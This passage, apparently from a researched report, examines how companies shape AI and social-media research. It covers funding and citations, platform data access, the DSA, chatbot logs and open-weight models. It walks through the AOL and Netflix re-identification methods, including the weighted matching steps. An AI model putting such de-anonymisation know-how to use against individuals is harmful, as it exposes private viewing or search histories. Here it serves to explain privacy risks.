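A company can also influence research by funding it. In *Big Tech-Funded AI Papers Have Higher Citation Impact*, Gnewuch and Ruas (2025) compared 49,811 papers from ten leading AI conferences, such as ICLR, CVPR and ACL, and sorted them by the funders thanked in the acknowledgements. They counted any funder that was neither public nor non-profit as industry, so this group includes many firms besides the Big Tech companies in the title.

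| Funding named in the paper, 2018–2022 | Papers | Median citations | Mean citations | Average age of the work cited |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Industry | 4,801 | 86 | 304 | 4.8 years |
| Public or non-profit | 25,190 | 44 | 171 | 4.9 years |
| None | 19,820 | 10 | 49 | Just over 5 years |

The share of papers with industry funding rose from 4 per cent in 2016 to 11 per cent in 2020, then fell to 9 per cent in 2022. Gnewuch and Ruas think companies may have moved some of their work to preprints and their own websites.

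The median industry-funded paper has about twice as many citations as the median publicly funded one. Gnewuch and Ruas also report that 12 per cent of industry-funded papers had high citation impact, against 4 and 2 per cent in the other groups. These percentages match each group's h-index (the largest number h for which h papers have at least h citations each) divided by its number of papers. The h-index grows more slowly than the number of papers, so this percentage tends to fall as a group gets larger.

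For example, in a group of 100 papers, the most cited might have 100 citations, the second 50, the third 33 and so on. The group's h-index would be 10, or 10 per cent of its size. Adding another 100 papers with the same citation counts would raise the h-index only to 14, or 7 per cent, although the papers are just as good. The method therefore favours the smallest group, which here is the industry-funded one.

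Funding is also a weak predictor of how many citations an individual paper will get. Gnewuch and Ruas found a correlation of 0.133 between funding type and citations and took this to mean that funding accounts for 13.3 per cent of the variation. The correct share is the square of the correlation, which is less than 2 per cent.

They describe industry-funded research as increasingly insular, meaning that it mostly cites work like itself. Industry-funded papers gave other industry-funded papers a share of their references about 2 percentage points above the average for the three groups. But papers in the other two groups favoured their own kind even more, so industry-funded work was the least insular by this measure. Industry-funded papers also cited slightly newer work than papers without funding did, by about three months on average. Companies fund a lot of language research, where ideas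 have changed quickly, and that alone might explain the difference.

The citation advantage has several possible causes. Companies may choose to fund researchers who are already well known. They also publish widely used tools. Researchers who use PyTorch, Meta's free software library, often cite the paper that introduced it, so some of these citations reflect the use of a free product and are weak evidence of the direction of ideas.

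Gnewuch and Ruas also could not consistently count free models, datasets or computing, the kinds of support that matter most here. Acknowledgements name grants, so a university team that had a public grant and built its whole paper on Llama would count as publicly funded.

### How funding can change a field without changing anyone's mind

*The Risks of Industry Influence in Tech Research* (Bak-Coleman, O'Connor and colleagues, 2025) reviews the ways companies can bias research on their own products. Most of these don't require fraud. Companies can keep unwelcome internal findings private, publish favourable ones, choose study designs unlikely to detect harm, and decide which outsiders get money or data.

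Company funding can change the direction of research through industrial selection, in which a company funds scientists whose interests already suit it and doesn't interfere with their work. Suppose 100 scientists study the harms of social media, half of them looking at users' choices and half at how the platforms work, and each publishes two papers a year. A company gives grants to 20 scientists in the first half, who then publish twice as much. Papers on users' choices rise from 100 to 140 a year, and their share of the field rises from 50 to 58 per cent, although nobody has changed topic or altered a result. The funded scientists may then get better jobs and become editors and reviewers, which can widen the gap.

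There are precedents in other industries. Drug companies once supported heart researchers whose methods tended to show that certain medicines were safe, and many of those researchers became leaders in their field. Coca-Cola paid for research on lack of exercise as a cause of obesity. In technology research, Bak-Coleman and colleagues think work on users who share false news has drawn attention away from platform design.

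One of their examples compares the statistical standards of two studies. A 2010 study by Meta employees reported benefits to users' well-being using a loose threshold, which accepted results that chance would produce up to 10 per cent of the time. A later study of the 2020 US election, by Meta and academics, found that people who stopped using Facebook were slightly less likely to vote for Donald Trump. The researchers treated this result as statistically insignificant after correcting for the number of tests, though it would have passed the looser threshold. The contrast is suggestive, but social scientists had become stricter about such corrections in the decade between the studies, and researchers who test many outcomes should make them.

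The review argues from selected examples and does not estimate how much companies have changed research. Its proposals include stricter disclosure of company ties, independent ethics review for company experiments and more public money for independent work.

Some of the same researchers then examined 295 papers in *Science*, *Nature*, *PNAS* and related journals for company ties (Bak-Coleman, West and colleagues, 2026, *Industry Influence in High-Profile Social Media Research*). They looked for anyone who had recently worked for or received money from Meta, X, Google or Microsoft, or had published with their employees. They found such ties for 49 per cent of the papers, but only 20 per cent mentioned any in print. Only 21 per cent of the 1,210 researchers had ties, and the most connected tenth accounted for 79 per cent of the years of company support.

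The papers fell into five topics. Ties were unusually common in research on how people share misinformation and unusually rare in research on how platforms work, as the theory of industrial selection would predict. The misinformation group had nearly twice as many papers as the platform group, though each paper had about half as many citations. But the ties include coauthoring a paper with a company employee, which is a weak sign of influence. Bak-Coleman and colleagues also say they can't tell whether companies changed what scientists studied or supported those who were already studying it. Under industrial selection, a company influences the field either way, but only if the funded scientists would have published less without the money.

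### Do companies lead or follow?

Companies may also fund research and release datasets and models in areas that researchers are already moving into. Microsoft's COCO dataset fits this explanation quite well. Academics began running yearly contests in finding objects in photographs in 2005, and the field was booming by the time COCO appeared. But COCO changed how researchers measured success at the task, which probably affected the methods they developed.

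The recent language benchmarks follow the same pattern. MMLU, MATH and GSM8K all came out in 2020 or 2021, but their use rose sharply only in 2023, after ChatGPT had made language models the centre of attention. Free data alone had not been enough to change what researchers worked on. However, ChatGPT was a company's product, so OpenAI may have changed the direction of research far more by selling a service than by publishing a dataset.

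Industry funding also grew fastest between 2016 and 2020, several years after neural networks had started to beat older methods. This timing is consistent with companies following promising work, though their money may then have sped it up.

Free resources from companies also brought more people into the field, according to *The miracle of the commons and the democratization of science*, a post from the publisher Elsevier. Papers at NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, came from about 200 institutions in 2013 and about 1,300 in 2020. The post attributes the increase to cloud computing, large datasets and free software, including Google's TensorFlow and Meta's PyTorch. The conference also accepted about five times as many papers in 2020 as in 2013, so most of the increase in institutions may reflect the conference's growth. But research topics can still narrow while more institutions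 take part, if the newcomers all work on the same few benchmarks.

### A cleaner test: satellite images

Economists can better judge whether access to data affects research when that access changes for reasons unrelated to what scientists want to study. *Improving data access democratizes and diversifies science* (Nagaraj, Shears and de Vaan, 2020) examines such a case in Landsat, a series of American satellites that have photographed the Earth since 1972.

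In 1985 the US government handed the programme to a private operator, which charged $4,400 per image and did not let buyers share images. In 1995 the government took the programme back, cut the price to $2,500 and let scientists share images for free. A study of three places at two dates needs six images, so its cost fell from $26,400 to $15,000, or to nothing if a colleague already had the images. The images became free only in 2008, according to *Current and near-term advances in Earth observation for ecological applications*, so researchers can use the 1995 change to study only the effect of cheaper, shareable data.

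Nagaraj and colleagues matched about 24,000 papers to blocks of the Earth's surface, each about 115 miles across. Because of clouds and technical faults, some blocks had many good images by 1985 and others had few. Cheaper images should help research on the well-covered blocks more, so the researchers compared how much the number of papers grew in each group.

In an invented example, papers per 100 blocks rise from 5 to 25 a year in the well-covered group and from 4 to 9 in the other. The estimated effect is the first increase minus the second, or 20 − 5 = 15. Subtracting the second increase removes the effect of anything that raised research everywhere, such as growing interest in the environment.

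Relative to the comparison group, the number of papers per block increased about threefold and the number of highly cited papers about sixfold, though both started from very low levels. Cloudy places differ from clear ones in other ways, and research on dry regions might have grown faster anyway. Nagaraj and colleagues reduced this concern by comparing Landsat research with more than 50,000 other papers in earth and environmental science and by repeating the analysis without China, and the results held.

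Growth was also stronger among scientists at lower-ranked universities and in poorer countries. Papers by newcomers to Landsat introduced 3,982 new study locations, compared with 1,965 in papers with at least one experienced user. Newcomers tended to study places closer to home and introduced new subjects, such as the spread of a disease carried by freshwater snails in China. These findings about diversity are descriptive, because they aren't based on the comparison between blocks.

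Landsat research became more varied after access improved, while machine-learning research concentrated on fewer datasets between 2015 and 2020. One likely reason is that satellite images come without a task or a score. A scientist in Sichuan can use them to study a local question, and no ranking compares the resulting paper with one about Arizona. Researchers who use a benchmark, by contrast, gain most by working on the same problem as everyone else. Open-weight models and training datasets are more like satellite images in this respect, so they may affect the range of research topics differently than benchmarks do.

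Company releases are hard to test in the same way. A company chooses when to publish, often just as interest in a subject is rising, and the release usually reaches every researcher at once, leaving no obvious comparison group without access. The asset is also new, whereas Landsat's older images were the same before and after the price cut. Habibi faced these problems when studying Meta's first LLaMA model, which came out between ChatGPT and GPT-4.

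Meta excluded the European Union from the Llama 4 licence, which comes closer to a natural experiment because researchers in Britain could use the model while those in France could not. But researchers in France could switch to Qwen or DeepSeek, and it is hard to stop copies of a model from crossing a border. If French and British research developed alike, it might only mean that Llama 4 was easy to replace.

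## Data that companies let researchers see, and withdraw

Satellite images reveal little about individual people, so a government can let anyone copy them. Records of what people search for, watch and post are harder to share. Social scientists value these records because they cover the same person over time, but that also makes the person easy to identify. Companies learned this after AOL published search logs and Netflix published film ratings in 2006.

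### How outsiders put names to numbers

AOL replaced each customer's name with a number, but it used the same number for all of a customer's searches. Anyone with the file could read three months of one person's searches in order. Reporters from The New York Times identified customer 4417749 in three steps:

1. They gathered her searches, which included landscapers in Lilburn, a small town in Georgia, and house sales in a neighbourhood nearby.
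2. They noticed that she had looked up several people with the same surname.
3. They searched for local residents with that surname and found a 62-year-old widow, who confirmed that the searches were hers.

No single search gave her away. People look up their own town, relatives and illnesses, and few others share the whole combination.

The Netflix file contained no text at all, only a customer number, a film, a rating from one to five and a date. Arvind Narayanan and Vitaly Shmatikov, then computer scientists at the University of Texas at Austin, showed in 2008 that this was enough. An attacker needs to know a few films that the target has rated, perhaps from reviews on the public website IMDb. The method then works as follows:

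1. Compare those films, ratings and dates with every record in the file and give each record a score.
2. Count a match on an obscure film for more. The weight is 1/log n, where n is the number of customers who rated the film, so a film with 50 ratings counts about three times as much as one with 100,000.
3. Accept the record with the highest score only if it is well ahead of the runner-up.

A rough calculation with invented numbers shows how a few ratings can identify a customer. Suppose one customer in 1,000 rated a certain film, and one in 50 of those did so in the same fortnight as the target. About 10 of the 480,000 customers in Netflix's dataset would fit. Matching a second, equally obscure film in the same way will usually leave only the target.

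Narayanan and Shmatikov calculated that knowing eight of a customer's ratings would be enough to single out 99 per cent of the customers in the file Netflix had released, even if two of the ratings were wrong and the dates were off by up to two weeks. They also compared the file with the public reviews of a few dozen IMDb users and found two very strong matches, though only Netflix could have confirmed them. A viewing history can hint at a person's politics, religion or sexuality. Netflix planned a second contest but cancelled it in 2010, after a lawsuit and questions from the US Federal Trade Commission.

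A company can make such a file safer by rounding the dates, dropping rare items or adding random errors. Each change also removes detail that researchers may need.

### Access that companies granted and withdrew

Most companies let researchers see users' records only through an API. *Post-Post-API Age* (Mimizuka, Brown and colleagues, 2025) describes the years from about 2010 as a "golden age" for this kind of research. The companies built most of these APIs for businesses, such as firms that upload videos automatically, and academics benefited incidentally. In 2021, however, Twitter opened an academic track that let approved researchers search its full archive and collect up to 10 million tweets a month for free.

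In 2018 the press revealed that Cambridge Analytica, a political consulting firm, had obtained data on tens of millions of Facebook users through an academic's quiz app. Facebook then restricted its main API so severely that researchers had no permitted way to collect its data systematically. It offered some researchers a dataset through a partnership called Social Science One, but half of the data was missing because of a production error, according to Mimizuka and colleagues. Researchers who receive only a processed extract can easily overlook such a mistake.

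Twitter ended free access to its data in 2023, after Elon Musk bought the company. The new prices ran from $100 a month for 10,000 tweets to $5,000 a month for a million. Academics had been able to collect 10 million tweets a month for free, which would cost $50,000 at the higher tier's rate. Reddit also restricted its free API.

Language models gave companies a commercial reason to restrict access to posts, which are useful training text. Pierri, Araujo and colleagues (2025), in *Research Opportunities and Challenges of the EU's Digital Services Act*, write that platforms have restricted access partly to stop rival AI developers from training on their data. A company can therefore have good reasons to publish a model's weights while restricting access to its users' posts, since private data is an asset that competitors can't copy.

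Meta also owned CrowdTangle, a tool that showed how public posts spread on Facebook and Instagram. It mainly covered accounts with more than 25,000 followers, but it was easy to use and many journalists relied on it. In 2021 The New York Times reported that some Facebook executives disliked the unflattering lists of popular posts that journalists made with it. Meta closed CrowdTangle in August 2024, less than three months before the US presidential election.

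CrowdTangle's replacement, the Meta Content Library, includes data that CrowdTangle lacked, such as view counts and the text of comments. But Meta admits only academics and researchers at non-profit organisations, which shuts out most newsrooms, and users of its API must analyse the data on a controlled remote computer. In a survey of 180 researchers by Mimizuka and colleagues, 12 said they had not applied to the library because they found the application process problematic, while 4 already had access. The respondents were volunteers from professional networks, so the survey can't show how common these problems are.

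The closures also affect governments that need evidence. Boutopoulou (2026), in *Why the UK Needs Better Social Media Data Access*, notes that Meta has agreed to new limits on teenagers' use of its apps in the United States, and asks who outside the company will be able to tell whether the limits work.

### Independence by permission

A company that shares its data generously can still influence research by deciding who works with the data and how. The best-documented case is a collaboration between Meta and a team of academics on the 2020 US election, which produced the finding on Facebook use and votes for Donald Trump. The academics and Meta's employees designed the studies together and registered their plans in advance. Meta's employees ran the analyses on users' raw data, which the academics could not handle freely. The academics had final say over the papers' content, and Meta did not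 pay them.

Meta let an outside observer, the communication scholar Michael Wagner, follow the project. He judged the studies rigorous but did not recommend the arrangement as a model, calling it "independence by permission". The academics could study only what Meta agreed to, and they relied on its employees to explain what data existed. Pierri and colleagues report that platform representatives have since proposed a similar arrangement, in which researchers state their hypotheses and the platforms test them.

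A later dispute over one of the studies showed what outsiders can miss. The study, published in *Science* in 2023, followed more than 20,000 consenting users on each platform. It moved some of them from the usual algorithm-ranked feed to one that showed the newest posts first, and left the rest on the usual feed for comparison. Users on the newest-first feed saw more content from untrustworthy sources, so the algorithm appeared to be filtering some of it out.

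In 2024 another group of researchers wrote to *Science* that Meta had temporarily changed its algorithm around the election, during the experiment, to limit misinformation. They estimated that the share of untrustworthy news in users' feeds had fallen by about a quarter. This could make the algorithm seem to filter out more untrustworthy news than it normally does. Suppose untrustworthy sources normally make up 5 per cent of the newest-first feed and 4 per cent of the ranked feed, so the algorithm lowers their share by one percentage point. If emergency measures cut the ranked feed's share to 3 per cent, the algorithm appears to lower it by two.

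The researchers defended their study. They had warned in the paper that the results might have been different outside a polarised election campaign or with another ranking system. That is a fair defence of the comparison, which described the algorithm as it ran at the time. But many readers wanted to know how Facebook's algorithm usually works, and the paper did not mention that Meta had temporarily altered it. Pierri and colleagues think the omission made Meta's platforms look better at curbing misinformation than they normally are.

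### What users see and what researchers can retrieve

Several audits have compared the output of research APIs with the platforms themselves. The most detailed is Bekavac and Mayer's *Platforms' Research API Data Access* (2026). They set up one fake account on Instagram and one on TikTok and had both interact mainly with political posts. The Instagram account ran for almost four months before the 2024 US election, and the TikTok account for seven weeks around the German election of February 2025. The researchers' software saved everything the platforms sent to the browser, including more than 4,000 recommended posts. Between March and June 2025, they looked for the same posts in the Meta Content Library and TikTok's Research API.

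They report that researchers could retrieve about half of the Instagram posts and three-quarters of the TikTok posts. The Instagram figure depends on a rule that has since changed. Meta's library leaves out accounts with few followers, and Meta has lowered the minimum follower count twice. The table shows how many of the collected posts would be included under each minimum.

| Minimum followers | When the limit applied | Posts researchers could reach |
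|---|---|---|
| 25,000 | Until November 2024 | 50.7% |
| 1,000 | From November 2024 | 88.6% |
| 100 | From November 2025 | 97.5% |

The headline figure of a loss of half is therefore out of date, but it shows how much one company decision can hide. Recommendation algorithms often show people posts from small accounts, so the old limit hid from researchers much of what an ordinary user saw.

Most of the missing TikTok posts had probably disappeared from the platform itself. By 4 March 2025, 23 per cent of the posts were no longer online, which accounts for nearly all of the missing quarter. At least 7 per cent of these posts had more than a million plays. Only 54 per cent of political posts were still available in March, compared with 79 per cent of the others.

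A good argument for removing deleted posts from research data is that people who delete their posts may not want anyone to study them, a choice AOL's customers never had. But a rule that does this also removes posts that the platform took down for breaking its rules, which disinformation researchers most need to see. TikTok also requires researchers to refresh their data at least every 30 days and delete whatever is no longer available, so they may not be allowed to keep the data behind a published result.

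Researchers also receive less information about each post than a browser does. For one Instagram post, the browser received 236 data fields and the library's API returned 100 of them. For TikTok, Bekavac and Mayer rely on a 2023 comparison, in which the website returned 186 fields and the API 32. The exact shares are uncertain because they come from one post and one old comparison, and many of the missing fields may be unimportant technical details. Others, judging by their names, record whether the platform added a warning to a post or reduced its reach, which researchers can't see through either API. Both APIs also leave out Instagram's short-lived Stories and live broadcasts.

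Even available data can take a long time to collect. Meta lets researchers make 1,000 queries and collect 500,000 comments a week. The most commented post in the sample had about 3.2 million comments, so collecting them all would take more than six weeks.

The audit followed two accounts with political interests during elections, when platforms remove more posts than usual. The percentages would probably differ for sport or cookery, but the limits and deletion rules apply to every subject.

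### What European law requires

The European Union's Digital Services Act gives researchers a legal right to some of this data. Its Article 40 creates two routes to data from services with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. There were 28 such services after the August 2026 designations, according to Slaughter and May's *ChatGPT, Reddit and Roblox join the DSA big leagues*. The research has to help people understand "systemic risks" in the EU, which include illegal content and threats to fundamental rights, elections, public health and children.

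| | Public data, Article 40(12) | Other data, Article 40(4) |
|---|---|---|
| Examples | Posts and comments that anyone can see | Personal recommendation histories, internal documents |
| Who may apply | Researchers independent of commercial interests, with or without a university post | Researchers at a research organisation who promise to publish their results for free |
| Who decides | The platform | The regulator in the country where the platform has its EU base, usually Ireland |
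| In effect since | 2023 | October 2025 |

Under both routes, researchers must be able to protect the data and may ask only for what their project needs, but they don't have to live in the EU. The law doesn't define "publicly accessible", and platforms have tended to read it narrowly. A legal analysis on Verfassungsblog (2025) argues that the phrase should cover whatever platforms display to the public.

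Article 40 helps only some researchers. A linguist who wants to use posts to study how slang spreads has no obvious claim to them, because slang is not a systemic risk. Researchers doing that kind of work still depend on what companies choose to offer.

### How Article 40 has worked so far

In December 2025 the European Commission fined X, formerly Twitter, 120 million euros under the Digital Services Act. Marsh and Seiling (2026) report in *What the X Fine Reveals About Data Access Under Article 40* that 40 million of this was for obstructing researchers. In the first five months, X had no process for assessing researchers' applications for data access and approved none. In May 2024 it accepted 4.7 per cent of applications, which were handled by three part-time employees. The access it granted was no better than what anyone could buy for $5,000 a month.

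The Commission also decided that platforms may not charge researchers in a way that restricts their access to public data, or reject them because they have no university post or live outside the EU. A platform's terms may not forbid eligible researchers from scraping (collecting public pages with their own software). The Commission gave X until mid-April 2026 to present a plan for complying.

Approval rates vary on other platforms. About three-quarters of applications to X fail, while TikTok has approved about three-quarters of those it received, according to *Making Meaningful Use of the EU's Digital Services Act* (Bruns, 2026) and a later conference note by Bruns. These figures are only roughly comparable because some come from the platforms' own reports and others from researchers who chose to report their experience. Researchers whose applications are approved may still get poor data.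 In October 2025 the Commission preliminarily found that Meta and TikTok had both breached their duties to researchers, partly because their tools gave incomplete or unreliable data. Meta made binding commitments on 30 November 2026, but they concern how users report illegal content and appeal against decisions, according to the European Commission's *Commission accepts Meta's commitments under the DSA*.

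Access to non-public data has been even slower. *First research requests to access Big Tech data are under review* (Brandstätter, 2026) reported that researchers had filed almost 50 requests by May 2026 and that none had yet obtained access. Bruns noted in mid-September that regulators had still not approved any of the requests.

Goanta and Iamnitchi (2026), in *If at first you don't succeed*, describe how their own request for data was refused. Their team of two computer scientists and a lawyer from Dutch universities wanted TikTok data on paid political content during Romania's 2024 presidential election. They applied on 28 October 2025, the first day the EU's portal was open, and the Irish regulator, Coimisiún na Meán, refused them on 19 February 2026 for failing five of the seven conditions. They could not even prove that they worked at universities, because their documents were not in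 one of the regulator's official languages.

Goanta and Iamnitchi largely blame their own preparation. They had treated the request like a grant application, but it is a legal procedure under Irish law that needs a university's lawyers and security staff. They also applied before the regulators had published much of their guidance. Their case is evidence that the law demands a lot from researchers. It had not reached the stage at which TikTok could resist. According to Mondaq, once the regulator approves a researcher, it sends the platform a formal request, and the platform can then ask for changes, go to mediation or appeal.

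Even if a team's application for data succeeds, other scientists may not be able to check much of its work. Goanta and Iamnitchi expect contracts to bar the team from sharing the data with anyone else, including the reviewers of its papers.

### Records of conversations with chatbots

AI companies hold a newer kind of platform data, people's conversations with chatbots. These resemble AOL's search logs but are often more revealing, because people describe their illnesses, jobs and relationships in full sentences. Companies therefore have a strong privacy reason not to publish them, and a commercial one, since the conversations help them improve their models.

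Anthropic publishes summaries instead. Its Economic Index, which began in February 2025, uses a system called Clio to group conversations without showing them to analysts:

1. A language model summarises each conversation and leaves out details that could identify the user.
2. Software groups similar summaries, and a model gives each group a title.
3. The system drops groups with too few users, because a very small group could point to one person.

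For the first Index, Anthropic matched about a million conversations from its Claude app to a US government list of the tasks that make up each occupation. About 37 per cent concerned computing and mathematical work. Anyone can download the resulting percentages, but not the conversations.

A company's choice of sample can greatly affect the results. In *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research*, Strauss, Moure and colleagues (2025) objected that Clio covered only people who used the app and no businesses that used the API. Anthropic added API traffic to the Index in September 2025. Businesses handed whole tasks to the model in 77 per cent of that traffic, while app users did so in about half of their conversations. Judging business use from the app alone would therefore have understated how much companies were automating.

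Findings also depend on which company the data comes from. In the same month, OpenAI published a study of about a million ChatGPT conversations, which found that only about 4 per cent of messages concerned programming. Claude attracts many more programmers, and the two companies also sorted their conversations differently. Outsiders can't tell how much each of these factors contributes to the difference in results, because they can't apply one set of categories to both collections.

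Published percentages can also hide growth. If programming falls from 40 to 30 per cent of conversations while total use triples, programming conversations rise from 40 to 90 for every 100 conversations at the start. A reader who sees only the percentages might conclude that programmers were losing interest.

Analysts can use these releases to compare places, occupations and periods within one company's service, as long as the company keeps its method the same. They can't use the releases to check whether the model sorted conversations correctly, whether its advice was right, or what happened to users afterwards. They also can't see which analyses the company ran but didn't publish.

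Strauss and colleagues list other records that only the companies hold, including reports of safety incidents, the data used for fine-tuning and the results of internal tests. In their collection of 9,439 papers on generative AI, 4 per cent of those from companies and 6 per cent of those from leading universities dealt with risks such as misinformation, persuasion, or medical and financial use. Lack of data may explain why academics write so little about these subjects, but it can't explain why companies, which hold the data, also write little about them.

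Researchers can also ask users directly for their data. Ai2 and several universities built WildChat, a dataset of about a million conversations, by offering free ChatGPT access to people who agreed to have their chats published. Other researchers can read the full text, but people who accept such an offer are probably not typical users, and they may avoid private subjects.

European law may soon give researchers access to some of the companies' records. The Commission designated ChatGPT as a very large search engine under the Digital Services Act on 31 August 2026, and OpenAI must comply by January 2027. Researchers would have to request private conversations by the slower route, through the Irish regulator if OpenAI's EU base remains in Dublin. The Act has no category for chatbots, so it is unclear how far the duty extends to uses of ChatGPT unrelated to search. Anthropic's Claude has not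 been designated, so what researchers can see of its use still depends on what Anthropic chooses to publish.

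## Dependence on a few suppliers, and what might reduce it

Article 40 gives European researchers a legal claim to some platform data, but nobody has a legal claim to a company's models. Researchers who build their work on a model may need a service that its supplier can shut down, a new free version when the current one goes out of date, or chips and cloud computers that only a few companies sell.

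Researchers who download a model can run it without the supplier's service, but they still depend on the supplier for the next version. Downloading reduces their need for expensive hardware only if the model is small.

| How the researcher uses the model | Service | Next version | Chips and cloud |
|---|---|---|---|
| Closed model through an API | The company can shut, reprice or restrict it | The company decides | Included in the price |
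| Open-weight model on a rented service | The host can change or drop it, but another host may offer it | The developer decides | Included in the price |
| Own copy, up to about 30 billion parameters | Not needed | The developer decides | A good laptop or desktop computer |
| Own copy, hundreds of billions of parameters | Not needed | The developer decides | A cluster or rented cloud computers |

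### How each kind of dependence works

A company can restrict researchers' use of a model without retiring it. Dong and colleagues note that Anthropic and OpenAI block some requests about biology, chemistry and nuclear physics, because the answers could help someone build a weapon. Small automatic classifiers usually make these decisions, and they sometimes block legitimate research. Governments can also intervene, as in 2026, when the US government directed Anthropic to suspend access to its Fable model.

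In late 2025 Anthropic promised to keep the weights of its publicly released models for as long as the company exists. The promise doesn't cover continued access to the models, because storing the files is cheap but running every old model for customers gets more expensive as the number of models grows.

A downloaded copy of a model protects a finished study better than a continuing one. Suppose a political scientist has used the same copy since 2024 to label parliamentary speeches. The labels stay comparable from year to year, but the model knows nothing about parties founded after it was trained. The researcher can train it further on recent text, which closed models don't allow. This updates its knowledge but won't give it the reasoning ability of a newer model.

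The hardware a model needs depends mainly on its size. The memory required, in gigabytes, is

billions of parameters × bits per parameter / 8.

Software can shrink a model by storing each weight in 4 bits instead of the 8 assumed so far, though this lowers its quality somewhat. A 7-billion-parameter model then needs 3.5 gigabytes and a 70-billion-parameter one needs 35. Size also affects speed, because the computer reads the weights from memory for every token. If the memory delivers 50 gigabytes a second, the smaller model can produce at most about 14 tokens a second and the larger one about 1.4, which is too slow for most work. Kimi K3.1 Pro would still need 1.4 terabytes of memory at 4 bits.

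Models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, the most common sizes in the ACL Anthology, therefore run on computers that many researchers already own.

### The argument that openness strengthens large companies

David Gray Widder, Meredith Whittaker and Sarah Myers West set out the best-known case against relying on openness in *Why 'Open' AI Systems Are Actually Closed, and Why This Matters*, which *Nature* published in 2024. Whittaker heads the messaging service Signal, and West co-directs the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of large technology companies. Their argument has five steps:

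1. An open model lets outsiders inspect it, reuse it and build on it. Many models that companies describe as open allow the last two but not much inspection.
2. Developers need enormous amounts of computing power, data and human labour to build a competitive model. A few companies control these, and publishing a model doesn't share them out.
3. Businesses that run a free model for many users usually rent computers from the same few companies.
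4. Companies that publish models and tools set the standards that other developers follow, so the companies can easily use outsiders' improvements in their own products.
5. Companies use the language of openness to argue against regulation.

They conclude that openness alone won't spread power over AI more widely and can entrench the companies that already have it, though they don't argue against publishing models.

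The evidence is stronger for some steps than for others. As the first step suggests, few companies publish their training data, and people increasingly choose models released without it. DeepSeek and Moonshot complicate the second step, because they are young companies whose models compete with those of the American giants. But both were well funded, and Alibaba is a large investor in Moonshot. Competition between hosts weakens the third step, because a business can move a free model to whichever host is cheapest. Nvidia is the clearest example of the fourth, since its free models and training data encourage people to buy its chips. How much companies learn from what outsiders build is less clear, because Jamison and Yu's estimate is based on only 62 pairs of models.

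The main reply, from Microsoft and the other signatories of the July 2026 letter, is that open weights let customers leave a supplier, because they can run the model wherever they like. Many of the signatories sell the chips and cloud computing those customers would use, so the letter is weak evidence against the third and fourth steps. The history of Llama is better evidence, because developers kept their copies when Meta closed its main line of models, and many had already moved to Qwen.

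But they could leave Meta only because Alibaba was publishing models. Users of open weights can choose between suppliers, but few could build a comparable model if all the suppliers stopped publishing. The reply is therefore strong for existing models but much weaker for future ones.

Many open releases now come from China, and they may not continue. In a speech at a Shanghai conference in July 2026, Xi Jinping called for openness in AI but also for security and "controllability". *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?* (Webster, 2026) concludes that the Chinese government has not yet decided how to balance the two.

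### A test: the software that runs models at home

Lee, Li and Widder (2026), in *Open at the Edge, Captured at the Center*, later looked for the same concentration in software for running models on personal computers. They studied llama.cpp, a free program that Georgi Gerganov started in March 2023 so that people could run Meta's first LLaMA model on ordinary computers. Popular applications such as Ollama and LM Studio are built on it. If openness gives users independence, that independence should be easiest to see here, because people who run a model at home need no cloud company.

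Lee and colleagues examined 7,681 code changes that the project accepted between March 2023 and March 2026. They sorted the changes by the part of the program each one affected and used e-mail addresses and public profiles to identify the contributors' employers. They also read company announcements and blogs to find out why companies took part.

The program has made people less dependent on any one chipmaker. By March 2026 it could use 17 kinds of hardware interface, including ones from Apple, Intel, AMD and Huawei, and it supported 104 families of models. But Lee and colleagues found three ways in which large companies had gained influence:

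- Contributors without an identified company made about 65 per cent of the changes in the first months and about 30 per cent by 2026.
- Nvidia's engineers made almost none of the changes to Vulkan, a shared interface meant to work with any company's graphics chips, until late 2024, and about half of them by 2026. One of their additions works only on Nvidia's chips.
- Gerganov and the core team joined Hugging Face in February 2026. The program's tools for converting and loading models already relied heavily on Hugging Face's website and file conventions.

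The companies that publish models did little of the work to make them run, and volunteers and the core team did most of it. Among 69 model families with at least five accepted changes, the typical developer contributed none of the changes, and all the developers together contributed 6.7 per cent. Researchers also contribute, and the most active individual contributor to support for Nvidia's chips was at the Karlsruhe Institute of Technology.

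These findings partly support Widder, Whittaker and West. A fall in volunteers' share of changes doesn't necessarily mean they are doing less. If they made 130 of 200 changes in one quarter and 300 of 1,000 in a later one, their share would fall from 65 to 30 per cent while the number they made more than doubled. Counting changes also gives a corrected typing error the same weight as a major redesign. Lee and colleagues did not show that Hugging Face or Nvidia had used its position against users. Their study is also not an independent test, because Widder worked on both.

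The program's licence also lets anyone copy the code and continue without Hugging Face. If a laboratory stores its own copy of the program next to its weights, later changes in either company's plans can't affect a finished study. Relying on a website's file format is therefore much less serious than relying on a company to train the next model. The hardware finding is more serious, because researchers who buy new computers have to choose whichever chips the software supports best.

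Lee and colleagues propose three remedies. The US Federal Trade Commission could use its existing powers to investigate how much local AI depends on one file format and one website. Developers of large open models could be required to supply tested software that works on at least one rival to Nvidia's chips. Public funders could pay people to maintain the programs. Public funding looks the safest for researchers. The software requirement would make each release more expensive, and in the game by Qiu and colleagues, a company facing higher costs may keep its model closed.

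### What European law exempts

The European Union's AI Act, passed in 2024, imposes duties on companies that offer general-purpose models in the EU. Article 53 exempts open-source models from some of these duties. To qualify, a developer must release the model under a licence that lets people use, change and share it, and must publish its weights and information about its architecture and use. The developer does not have to publish the training data.

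| Duty under the AI Act | Ordinary model | Qualifying open-source model |
|---|---|---|
| Keep technical documents ready for regulators | Yes | No |
| Give technical information to companies that build on the model | Yes | No |
| Appoint a representative in the EU, if based elsewhere | Yes | No |
| Have a policy for respecting copyright | Yes | Yes |
| Publish a summary of the training data | Yes | Yes |

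The European Commission's 2025 guidelines define "open-source" fairly strictly. A licence doesn't qualify if it allows only research use or requires very large companies to ask for permission. Llama's licences therefore don't qualify, but a model under Apache 2.0 can.

Models with "systemic risk" lose these exemptions, and their developers also have to assess and reduce serious risks. The Act presumes that a model belongs in this group if its training took more than 10²⁵ calculations. A common approximation of that number is

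6 × active parameters × training tokens,

because each token takes about two calculations per parameter to make a prediction and about four to correct the weights. A model like Kimi K3.1 Pro, with 104 billion active parameters, would reach the threshold after about 16 trillion tokens, slightly more than one pass through Hugging Face's FineWeb dataset. Only smaller open models are therefore sure of the lighter treatment.

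The Act separately exempts models developed and used solely for scientific research. A university that fine-tunes a model and publishes the result is also unlikely to take on the original developer's duties, because under the guidelines that happens only if the fine-tuning uses more than a third of the computing that went into the original. If a model was trained on 15 trillion tokens, fine-tuning it on a billion more uses about one fifteen-thousandth of the original computing.

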